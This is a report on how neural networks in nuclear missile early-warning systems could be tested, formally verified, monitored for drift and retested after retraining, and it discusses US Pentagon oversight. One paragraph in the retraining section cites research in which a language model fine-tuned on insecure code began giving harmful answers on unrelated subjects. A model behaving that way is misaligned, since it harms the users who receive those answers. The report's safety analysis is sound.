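One false assessment a century, or about one failure in 900,000 hours, is a looser standard than "ultrareliability", a term Butler and Finelli reserve for rates below one in ten million hours. But running more copies of a warning network wouldn't shorten the wait. Unlike a thousand aircraft flying through different weather, a thousand copies of the network would process data from the same sky and make the same mistakes.

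A popular shortcut was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

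They found one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing cuts the expected wait for a failure from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Missile warning partly fits this description. About 6,500 tracks arrive each month, or nine an hour, and a computer that processed ten a second could get through 23 million in 27 days. But engineers don't have 23 million independent tracks for which they know the right answers.

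Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined the other kinds of evidence that developers offered, such as good engineering practice and redundancy, and concluded that even in combination it often fell short by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought this was still true, although cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides the right answer for each case, are reliable. If analysts mislabelled one track in 10,000, a perfect network would appear to make more than 2,000 errors in 23 million trials, and someone would have to re-examine every one.

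They also reject the idea that testing stops being useful at a fixed failure rate, such as one in 10,000 uses, which some readers had attributed to them. How much engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available, so the sections below discuss each kind of evidence separately.

### Simulation and stress tests

A simulator can produce 23 million tracks with correct labels. If the network makes no errors on them, the test supports a claim about its error rate in the simulator. That claim applies to real operation only if the simulator produces the same kinds of events in the same proportions. Suppose it omits one kind of event that accounts for one real track in a million, and the network wrongly reports half of those as attacks. Testing on more simulated tracks would not reveal the problem, and in a century about eight such tracks would arrive and cause about four false assessments.

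Recorded data have gaps too. In nuclear monitoring, the events of interest are also rare. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at US national laboratories, says sparse data can make a representative test set "difficult or impossible" to assemble. It adds that developers short of data tend to evaluate on the same cases repeatedly. Information about the test then leaks into the design and inflates the scores.

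Stress tests need fewer trials than random tests because they concentrate on cases likely to cause errors. Suppose a satellite sees glare and falling debris together in one track out of 100,000. Engineers simulate 10,000 of these tracks and the network handles them all correctly, so its error rate on them is probably below 3 in 10,000. Because these tracks are so rare, they would then add at most 3 in a billion to the overall error rate, far below the limit of one in 7.8 million. Random testing would have needed about a billion tracks to include 10,000 of this kind.

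The calculation requires a trustworthy simulator of glare and debris and a good estimate of how often they coincide. It also covers only the hazards that someone has listed. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that methods for speeding up the testing of self-driving cars also depend on validated models. Stress tests are still worth running, because a failure exposes a fault that engineers can fix even if nobody knows how often the situation occurs.

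### Prior evidence

Besides a system's test record, engineers may have a sound design, years of experience with an earlier version and laboratory results on the sensors. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible error rate, and nobody can justify those probabilities.

Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a limited statement from an assessor, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this to self-driving cars, and *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extends it to neural networks.

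Suppose assessors are 90 per cent confident, before any testing, that a warning system will produce no more than one false attack assessment in 1,000 years. In the least favourable case, the other 10 per cent of the probability falls on a rate just above the target of one a century, because a much worse system would soon give itself away. After t years without a false assessment, their confidence that the system meets the target is at least

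0.9 × e^(−t/1000) ÷ [0.9 × e^(−t/1000) + 0.1 × e^(−t/100)]

Assessors who began 90 per cent confident that the error rate is low enough would reach 95 per cent after 83 years of testing instead of 300. If they began only 50 per cent confident, they would need 327 years. Prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of testing only if the assessors are already nearly sure, and they would have to justify their initial 90 per cent confidence in a network that has never processed a real attack.

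A small chance that such a claim is wrong can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, as claimed, while the other 10 per cent have an accident on one flight in 100. A passenger who can't tell which kind a new model is faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the bad 10 per cent. Strigini recommends weaker "backup" claims that would still hold if the main one failed. If engineers could show that even the bad models have an accident on no more than one flight in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

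Experience in service can reduce these doubts, but only if the records are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad examined a safety monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. When its logs recorded failures without separating false positives from false negatives, assessors could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they tried to use the data cautiously. A missile-warning filter's records could omit its misses altogether if the filter hides the tracks it rejects and nobody checks them. Years of apparently clean service would then be weak evidence of how many missiles it would miss.

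### Redundancy

Multiplying the error rates of separate systems can produce an impressively low combined rate from modest test results. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote on each answer, each with a failure probability of one in a million. If the programs fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, but they failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

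Testing revealed a large overlap there, but it can't rule out a small, dangerous one. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Testers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would estimate about three system failures in ten billion hours, a rate more than 300 times too low. Measuring the joint failures directly would take as long as testing the whole system.

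Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that electronic parts with separate power supplies and housings fail independently, because their failures have physical causes. A similar argument applies to the two-sensor check in early warning, at least at the sensors, but not to two networks trained on the same simulations.

### Narrower claims

Engineers can also limit the network to marking tracks as unlikely to be missiles. They might then need to show that it rejects at least 75 per cent of false tracks, which would take a few weeks of ordinary data. Showing that it wrongly marks fewer than one real missile in 1,000 is harder because it requires about 3,000 real events without a miss. Whether that is feasible depends on what counts as a real event. At 65 a year, the test would take 46 years, but on the other published count, six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift, it could take less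 than a year.

Adding checks after the network would also relax the requirement. If those checks caught 99 per cent of its false attack reports, the network could make one a year and the whole system would still produce only one a century. Engineers could test whether the network meets its yearly rate in about three years. But by the rule of three, showing that the checks catch 99 per cent would take about 300 false reports, all of them caught. At one a year, real operation would take three centuries to produce that many. Exercises could provide the evidence sooner if the people being tested treated a simulated alarm as they would a real one.

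Littlewood and Strigini think a looser requirement is legitimate if it is openly a decision about acceptable risk. They object when authorities demand a very low failure rate and then certify the system by a method that can't show it achieves that rate.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification mathematically proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set. Unlike testing, it can cover infinitely many inputs. The most studied property is local robustness, which means a network keeps the same answer when each part of a known example changes by no more than a stated amount.

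The one-unit network from the start of the report calculated z = 4 × speed + 3 × altitude + 5 × brightness − 7. It gave a jet with its afterburner on (speed 0.2, altitude 0.2, brightness 0.7) a z of −2.1 and a score of 0.11. If each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.05, z can rise by at most 0.05 × (4 + 3 + 5) = 0.6. The score can then be at most about 0.18, which proves that no error of that size can push this jet over a threshold of 0.5. If each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.2, z can reach 0.3 and the score 0.57. The proof then fails, because the jet would cross the threshold if it were measured at speed 0.4, altitude 0.4 and brightness 0.9.

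Larger networks take more work to check because the limits have to be calculated through many layers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows how simple limits become too loose. Let a and b each lie between −1 and 1. Then a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2. Their sum is 2a, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a method that treats the two quantities as unrelated gives −4 to 4. Limits this loose can prevent the method from approving a safe network, though they never cause it to approve an unsafe one.

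Exact methods resolve these cases by splitting the problem in two at each ReLU unit, according to whether the unit passes on its total or outputs zero. Thirty undecided units could produce about a billion combinations. Good verifiers eliminate most combinations early, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no method is known to be fast on every network.

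In the 2026 edition of an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The largest is an image classifier, and the questions about it concern changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool answered every question about it. For image classifiers built as transformers, a newer and more complicated design, the organisers used versions with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The changes in those problems were limited to 1/255 of the brightness range, and the networks were only about 60 per cent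 accurate even on unchanged images.

Ladner and colleagues still call verification "an open problem". They also warn that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so an answer very close to a limit can change from one machine to another. But verification tools are improving quickly. An AI coding assistant largely built the tool that came second in 2026, over two months.

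Network size may not be the main obstacle to verifying machine learning in missile warning. Verification competitions have long used a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. A filter that uses a few dozen measurements of each track could be similarly small, and engineers might be able to verify it today. A network that takes in raw infrared frames would be much harder to verify.

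A more basic difficulty is deciding what to prove. Suppose engineers had proved that the Thule radar's software would correctly classify every signal within 3 per cent of a recorded example. An echo from the moon would not have been that close to any of the examples, so the software could still have classified it as a missile. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) acknowledges that formal methods give no meaningful information about changes larger than those they certify.

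One response is to describe realistic changes mathematically, for example with a generative model that adds fog or snow to an image, and to prove that the network tolerates all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes this approach and concedes that the guarantee is only as good as the model of the changes. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of change that someone thought to model.

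Proofs of general rules can do more. For example, engineers could try to prove that a network combining two sensors never raises an alarm when the radar signal is below 0.3, whatever the infrared signal. If they succeeded, the rule would hold even for a phenomenon nobody had imagined, as long as it left the radar signal low. The proof would fail for the small fusion network described earlier, which raised an alarm with a radar signal of 0.05. But a line of ordinary code after the network could enforce the same rule more simply, and neither approach would prevent a false alarm caused by something that produced strong signals in both sensors.

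### How nuclear systems are tested now

US Strategic Command already sets numerical requirements for parts of the nuclear system. A 2020 instruction, released with many figures removed, covers the testing of weapons and of the procedures for ordering their use. According to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), initial tests estimate a weapon's reliability and accuracy to a stated precision. Later testing must include enough tests each year to detect a given decline from the previous year's figures. A military service that can't run enough tests has to request a waiver and explain the added risk.

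The instruction also requires an estimate of the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry out every step in time. Where feasible, a flight test begins with a practice order, so it tests the communications and the crew as well as the missile. Twice a year, the Air Force rehearses a launch from the silos, including turning the keys, and stops just short of firing.

Radio links from airborne command posts to the missile fields receive a colour grade based on a year of results. A link that works at least 99 per cent of the time is green, and one below 96 per cent is red. About 300 consecutive successes would support a claim of 99 per cent reliability, so ordinary testing can check this standard. A limit of one false attack assessment in 7.8 million tracks is about 78,000 times stricter than a limit of one failure in 100.

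Commanders also cite experience. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months, which he took as evidence of the system's resilience. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with losing contact as often as once every nine months. The record also covers only peacetime. Hayes cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, who argued that nobody could give a meaningful single probability that communications would work during a nuclear attack, because links would fail and recover as the attack went on.

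All these tests measure whether an order would get through and the weapons would work, but not how often the warning system might prompt an order by mistake. Hayes also finds nothing in the instruction about the errors of AI software, and suggests adding rates of false positives and false negatives and tests against deliberately misleading inputs. Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that procedures for testing military AI were at a very early stage and needed to improve before anyone could safely use AI in systems that authorise force.

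## What would continuous quality control consist of?

Continuous quality control means routinely checking that a network's pre-deployment test results still apply, and taking the network out of use if they don't. Those tests show how the network performs on the data available at the time. It can become less accurate later, even if nobody changes its weights, because sensors age, countries build new missiles and engineers update other software in the chain.

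In most uses of machine learning, engineers eventually learn whether the model was right. A bank that uses a network to flag fraud finds out within weeks which payments were fraudulent. Engineers can similarly check a missile-warning network against real rocket launches, but they have never had a real nuclear missile attack to check its attack assessments against, so they have to rely on substitutes.

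| Substitute | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Missile test launches | Detection of real military missiles by the real sensors | Large salvos, unusual launch points, jamming |
| Space launches | Detection of real rockets at times usually known in advance | Military missiles and their flight paths |
| Missiles fired in regional wars | Real salvos, sometimes hundreds of missiles in a day | Most long-range missiles |
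| Synthetic events | Any scenario, including a massive attack | Whatever the simulation gets wrong |

These substitutes are much better at testing whether a network can recognise a missile than whether it can recognise an attack. A network that only filters tracks can therefore receive regular feedback on most of its work. One that estimates the probability of an attack can be checked only against simulations and its record of false alarms.

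### Conditions of use, labels and sealed tests

Quality control starts with a written statement of the conditions the network is meant for. For a track filter, this might list the satellites, viewing angles and missile types in its test data, the versions of the software that feeds it, and the largest number of simultaneous tracks it has handled in testing. Ordinary code can then mark any track that falls outside those conditions. A large attack would probably exceed the limit on simultaneous tracks. The statement should therefore also set out what crews do with the network's output beyond that limit, since they would have no time to work it out during an attack.

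The training and test data need similar control. Engineers should record where each track came from, who labelled it and any later corrections. Analysts should label tracks without seeing the network's score, or they may copy its mistakes into the data used to judge it.

A sealed test set is a collection of labelled examples that the developers never see. The main American rules on this are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems. It lets developers and testers share one test set but requires a second, independent set that testers withhold. The independent set must share no examples with the others, must include kinds of example not in the training data, and should grow over time.

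Keeping the sets separate is difficult. Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning*, studied image-recognition software for nuclear power plants. They warn that developers often can't tell how far public datasets overlap, and that hidden overlap can inflate test results. It can also give two supposedly independent networks a common weakness. In missile warning, several satellites may produce separate tracks of the same missile, so engineers should put all the tracks from one launch into the same set.

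A sealed set also uses up scarce data. The Space Force's figures imply roughly 65 real events a year, so it would take more than four years to collect a set of 300 real missiles, enough to support a claimed miss rate below 1 per cent. Developers could not train on any of them, and testers would need to replace any case they revealed to the developers.

If a network hasn't changed, rerunning the same recordings from the sealed set should give the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences. Any larger change points to faulty hardware or a corrupted copy of the software. Testing the network on new recordings in the set shows whether it still works on current missiles and sensor data.

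### Checking the inputs

Many faults are easier to catch before the data reach the network. Simple code can check that each measurement lies within a physically possible range, that timestamps are in order and that no sensor is stuck on one value. A one-line range check would have caught the faulty brightness reading of 3 in the earlier example.

Engineers need to monitor the health of the sensors separately. They can track the number of dead pixels, the background noise and the apparent brightness of stars, which should change little from month to month. If all the stars seem to fade, the sensor has probably lost sensitivity, and missile plumes may appear fainter in its images than in the network's training data.

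These checks can show that the data have changed, but not whether the change causes errors. A new satellite might slightly alter every measurement without causing any errors. A new type of decoy could cause many errors even though each measurement looks normal on its own.

### Monitoring for drift

Engineers also need to notice gradual changes in the network's output. A common method is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small departures from normal until their total is too large to be explained by chance.

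Suppose the Space Force's filter is in service and passes about 1,300 tracks a month, or 43 a day, as its development results imply. Suppose also that the daily count typically varies by about 6 in either direction (its standard deviation). To detect a lasting rise to about 49 a day, engineers set an allowance of 3, half the rise they want to detect. Each day they update a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's count − 43 − 3)

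They investigate when the total exceeds 30, which is five standard deviations. In this invented example, the filter starts to pass more tracks on day 4.

| Day | Tracks passed | Count minus 46 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 47 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 44 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 52 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 55 | 9 | 18 |
| 7 | 51 | 5 | 23 |
| 8 | 54 | 8 | 31 |

The total passes 30 on day 8. Even the highest daily count, 55, was only two standard deviations above normal, so no single day looked alarming. With these settings, a lasting rise to 49 a day would trigger an alert after about ten days on average. If nothing changed, a false alert would occur about once every two and a half years.

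That false-alert rate assumes each day's count is independent of the last. Cloud and glare can persist for days, so engineers would need to set the limit using real records. They would also have to find the cause of each alert. The count might rise because the filter has become less accurate, or because a war has started and more missiles are flying.

### Finding missed missiles

The daily count gives almost no information about missed missiles. Real events occur only about once every five or six days, so if the filter began to miss half of them, the average count would fall by less than 0.1 a day.

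Random checks of rejected tracks would not help much either. The filter would reject about 62,000 tracks a year. If it missed one real missile in ten, six or seven of those tracks would be missiles. Analysts who re-examined a random 1 per cent of the rejected tracks would find a missed missile about once every 15 years.

A better method is to list the launches known from other sources, such as radar, intelligence and public announcements, and check what the filter did with each one. If the filter missed one missile in ten, there would be a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one miss within 29 launches. That would take about five months at 65 events a year, or no more than a couple of days at the six to 20 missiles a shift that Hayes reports. The method works only if the system keeps the tracks that the filter rejects.

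A second CUSUM could track the scores the filter gives known missiles and raise an alert before the first miss. Suppose these scores used to average 0.89, against a threshold of 0.6, and now average 0.75. The filter may not have missed any missiles yet, but its average margin has nearly halved.

### Injecting known test signals

Real launches are too few and too similar to test the network fully, so engineers can also add synthetic missiles to its data and check whether it finds them. Adding ten a day would give them 300 results in a month. If the network found all 300, its miss rate on missiles of that kind would probably be below 1 per cent. Engineers could include types of missile that nobody has launched yet, though the results would depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

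The test covers more of the system if the test signal is added earlier. Adding a finished track tests only the filter. Adding a faint plume to the raw infrared images also tests whether the older software detects the plume and forms a track.

Crews could mistake a test for an attack. Simulated data triggered a false alarm at NORAD in 1979, and corrupted test messages triggered more in June 1980.

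One safeguard is to inject signals only into a duplicate of the live data and have a second copy of the network process it on a computer with no link to the crews' screens. This is much safer, but it doesn't test the hardware or links that crews use. If engineers inject signals into the live system, separate code has to remove them before they reach a screen. If engineers injected ten signals a day, code that failed to remove one in a million would show crews a false missile about once every 270 years. Because this code could be short and follow fixed rules, engineers could test it much more thoroughly than the network.

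### Incident reports and fallback

Crews and engineers need a shared definition of an incident. The Strategic Command instruction on missile warning already has separate terms for a false report and a missed missile. For a network, an incident could also include a confident answer on faulty data, a large disagreement with the older software, or a failure to detect an injected signal. Each report should preserve the raw data, the score and the software version so that engineers can reproduce the error. It should record false positives and false negatives separately, since Salako and Muhammad found that mixing them can make a system look safer than it is.

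If the network becomes unreliable, crews need something simpler to return to. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to support monitoring of systems in service, including the ability to go back to earlier versions or "safer modes". For a filter, the natural safe mode is to stop filtering and show every track. Crews would then have to examine about 215 tracks a day instead of 43, so the Space Force would need to keep enough trained people for five times the usual workload. Crews may be unable to use the fallback if they never practise it, or if the Space Force retires the older software when FORGE takes over.

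A fallback is harder to design for a network that creates alarms, because switching it off could remove a real warning. Switching it off automatically would be particularly dangerous, because a large attack would look like sudden, extreme drift. In the CUSUM example, 200 missiles arriving in one day would push the total far above 30. A drift alert should never hide a track or cancel a warning, but it can prompt crews to stop relying on the network's score and judge the satellite and radar data separately.

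Running the old and new software side by side would make a switch easier. It would also allow differential testing, in which engineers compare the outputs of similar programs and investigate the differences, though this can't reveal errors that both programs make.

### People, data and time

No public source appears to give the cost of monitoring a missile-warning network, but the Space Force's track counts allow a rough estimate of the staff needed for labelling. If an analyst takes ten minutes to label a track, labelling all 6,500 tracks a month would take about 1,080 hours, or seven full-time analysts. Labelling only the 1,300 that pass the filter would take one or two. Having two analysts label each track independently would double these figures. The analysts would need security clearances and experience with infrared data, and engineers would also have to maintain the simulator and investigate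 alerts.

The CUSUM calculation takes very little computing power, but engineers have to spend time investigating the alerts. A real system might need 50 such monitors, covering different satellites, regions and measurements. If each raised a false alert every two and a half years, engineers would have one to investigate about every 19 days even if nothing was wrong. Raising the alert limits would reduce the number of false alerts, but real drift would then take longer to detect.

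Some checks take years regardless of staffing because they need data from types of missile that countries rarely launch. A new satellite may also need months of recordings before engineers know what its normal data look like.

### What the Pentagon requires

The 2024 manual binds the American armed services and defence agencies. It covers secret programmes and the missile defence system, and it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples. Most of the warning networks discussed here would be of this kind. The manual excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, until test methods mature.

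Under the manual, each programme's test strategy must describe the sealed test set, include a plan for monitoring the system and identify which measures testers must re-evaluate as sensors and threats change. Programme managers must also set the criteria that trigger new testing after a system enters service. The manual sets no common limit on error rates and lets each programme tailor its measures to its mission, so a warning system could comply without showing that it met any particular false-alarm rate.

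The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, still listed the manual in July 2026, with no amendments (*DoW Manuals & Publications*). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives engineers more detailed advice on testing during development. Guidebooks have less force than manuals. In a briefing on the Pentagon's test policies, CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, explained that instructions and manuals set out what is required, while guidebooks cover how to do it.

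In a January 2026 memo (Department of War, 2026), however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers" to the rapid use of AI. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, which seems to include much of the manual. The memo's unclassified text doesn't mention nuclear forces, and there is no public evidence that the board has waived a test for a warning system.

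### Who would check?

The armed services run their own operational tests, and a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to that office, and its civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year and said it removed redundant work that did not help the department field weapons quickly.

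The office has since regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these figures for the office's oversight list and for the group that covers space and strategic weapons.

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts for space and strategic warfare | 14 (May 2025) | 3 (June 2025), then 9 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

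Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons entering service with undocumented faults. They had also lost some of the secure workspace they need for classified programmes, which is a particular problem for work as secret as early warning.

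New systems may also get less scrutiny if they take a faster purchasing route. In fiscal year 2024 the test office received $10.6 million to extend its oversight of fast-track programmes, but by February 2026 its list included only 15, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO they feared the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

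The office has also removed its public reports from its website, and in August 2026 two members of Congress demanded an explanation, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Even if testers found a fault in a warning network, outsiders might not hear of it.

Monitoring of AI elsewhere in the department appears uneven. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, so ten is a small sample, and nuclear warning may have stricter rules. Still, these answers show that the people running a project may not know about a written requirement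 to monitor it.

### Civil nuclear and aviation regulators

Civil regulators have no authority over nuclear command and control, but they have spent years on the same problem of showing that learned software is safe enough for a critical task. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from Adelard, a safety consultancy. It is a research report rather than a rule. It assumes that a network stops learning before it enters service, because showing that every possible later change would be safe is "likely to be infeasible in most cases". It recommends analysing the whole system, including the people who supervise it, before examining the network. In missile warning, that would mean working out what happens if the network is wrong before measuring how often it is wrong.

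American nuclear plants already check software more strictly when the danger is greater. Al Rashdan and colleagues explain that software needed to prevent or limit an accident must meet the full safety requirements, while other software may need only extra checks if it affects the plant's overall risk. A similar approach to early warning would require much more evidence for a network that can raise an attack alarm than for one that sorts tracks for a person to review.

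The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also treats "learned" software, which is fixed after training, separately from software that continues to learn in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate and to record data for safety checks in service. Airlines can collect such data on thousands of flights a day, so they get far more feedback than operators of early-warning systems can.

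### Two proposals for nuclear systems

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out "fail-safe reviews" that take account of AI. These comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews examine how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In the organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also wants governments to look beyond command and control to the intelligence and cyber tools that shape how leaders interpret a warning.

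Independent reviewers could find problems that a programme's own staff have overlooked or have reasons to play down. But the definition of a fail-safe review doesn't specify how often one should happen, what error rate is acceptable or who could order a network out of service. Periodic reviews also can't replace daily monitoring. A review every five years would be unlikely to catch a sensor fault that doubled false alarms for two weeks, unless someone had recorded it at the time.

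The Federation of American Scientists proposes that Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA, the agency that maintains American warheads and two Pentagon policy offices write a common framework for assessing AI risks. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it. They would measure how often a model confidently states falsehoods under realistic conditions, test the model with operators who are tired or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the software. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates American nuclear modernisation.

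The memo gives no pass mark, timetable or budget, and doesn't describe monitoring after a system enters service. It mainly concerns generative AI, while the networks most likely to process missile tracks are classifiers. Its tests would need to cover false alarms, missed missiles and drift to be useful for early warning.

The organizations applying the framework would also have a conflict of interest. Strategic Command would be judging software that it wants to use. In a January memo, Hegseth told the AI office to act as a "Wartime CDAO" and speed up the delivery of AI, so that office would be responsible both for getting a network into service quickly and for deciding whether it was safe enough.

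## What does retraining do to earlier test evidence?

A test result applies to one set of weights. Retraining refits some or all of those weights, usually with new data, so the network that returns to service is not the one that engineers tested.

Even if the network isn't retrained and its weights stay the same, earlier test results gradually become less relevant because conditions change. Stengel told C4ISRNET that Northrop has to add new foreign weapons to its filter's training, and new satellites change the data too. Backgrounds also change. According to Sodders, McCorvey's team expected geopolitical changes and special events to increase the number of both real and false tracks.

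### How a correction can cause a new error

The one-unit network from the start of the report detected both missiles at a threshold of 0.5, but it also mistook sunlight on a cloud for a missile. If engineers retrain it on the cloud alone, using the same small steps as before, the false alarm disappears after five steps.

| Object | Score before | Score after five steps | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
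|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary missile | 0.89 | 0.80 | Still detected |
| Sunlight moving along high cloud | 0.65 | 0.49 | False alarm removed |
| Unusually dim missile | 0.57 | 0.43 | Now missed |
| Jet with afterburner | 0.11 | 0.07 | Still ignored |

The network classifies three of the four objects correctly both before and after retraining, so a test of average accuracy would show no change. But retraining removed a false alarm and made the network miss the dim missile, even though the new data contained no missiles. The missile's score fell because the network uses the same weights for missiles and clouds. Engineers would normally include missiles in the retraining data, and a larger network can more easily treat the two differently. Its weights still affect many answers, so correcting one can have unintended effects on others.

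Fine-tuning a language model (training it further from its existing weights) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can for instance make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reported a 27.7 per cent rate of broad misbehaviour after such training. The cause is still disputed, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), and the measured rate depends on who or what judges the answers. A missile classifier is a much simpler kind of model, so the percentage does not apply to it.

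### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that trains on new data can abruptly lose abilities it learned from older data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) studied this in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, using a detector that finds drones in infrared video. They trained the detector on three public collections in turn. Nearly all the drones in the third collection were tiny or small, and practically none were large. After ordinary fine-tuning on that collection, the detector had lost 90 per cent of its original accuracy on the first one. Its ability to find large drones fell almost to zero within a single pass through the new data.

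The weights had barely changed. The old and new weights scored 0.987 on a scale where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the detector lost the ability because the new data contained nothing to reinforce it. Whatever the cause, engineers can't infer from a small change in the weights that the detector's behaviour has changed little.

A warning network could similarly get worse at detecting older, brighter missiles if engineers updated it mostly with recordings of a new, faint one. They would miss this loss if they tested the network only on the new missile, because those results would improve.

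Some forgetting is reversible. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes cases in which brief training on a few old examples restored the lost ability, so the knowledge was still in the network but was no longer being used. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) investigates the same possibility in an image network that learned ten tasks in sequence. Reversible forgetting could be quicker to repair, but that would not help a crew that relied on the network before anyone noticed the problem.

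### Negative flips

A new version of a model can be more accurate on average and still get some cases wrong that the old version got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these cases negative flips and calls their share of all test cases the negative flip rate.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured the rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They trained an old model on 500 categories and a larger new one on those 500 plus 500 more. The error rate on the original categories fell from 25.6 to 22.3 per cent. Their figures imply the following results for every 100 test photographs in those categories.

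| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 68.3 | 6.1 |
| Old model wrong | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The new model corrected about nine errors and introduced six. When the new model was the same size as the old one, the negative flip rate was 9.2 per cent and the error rate on the original categories rose to 28.4 per cent. Ricci and colleagues explain that adding categories leaves less room between them, so small shifts in the boundaries can change answers that they would not have changed before. Adding a new missile type to a classifier could have the same effect.

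The method trains the network to keep wider margins around the old categories and to imitate both the old model and a separately trained new one. It reduced the rate to 3.5 per cent with the larger model and 6.0 per cent with the smaller one.

A good missile filter should have a much lower rate of negative flips, because each one is an error by the new version. If the new version is wrong on one track in 1,000, at most one track in 1,000 can be a negative flip. But even at that rate, the affected tracks could all be missiles of one type.

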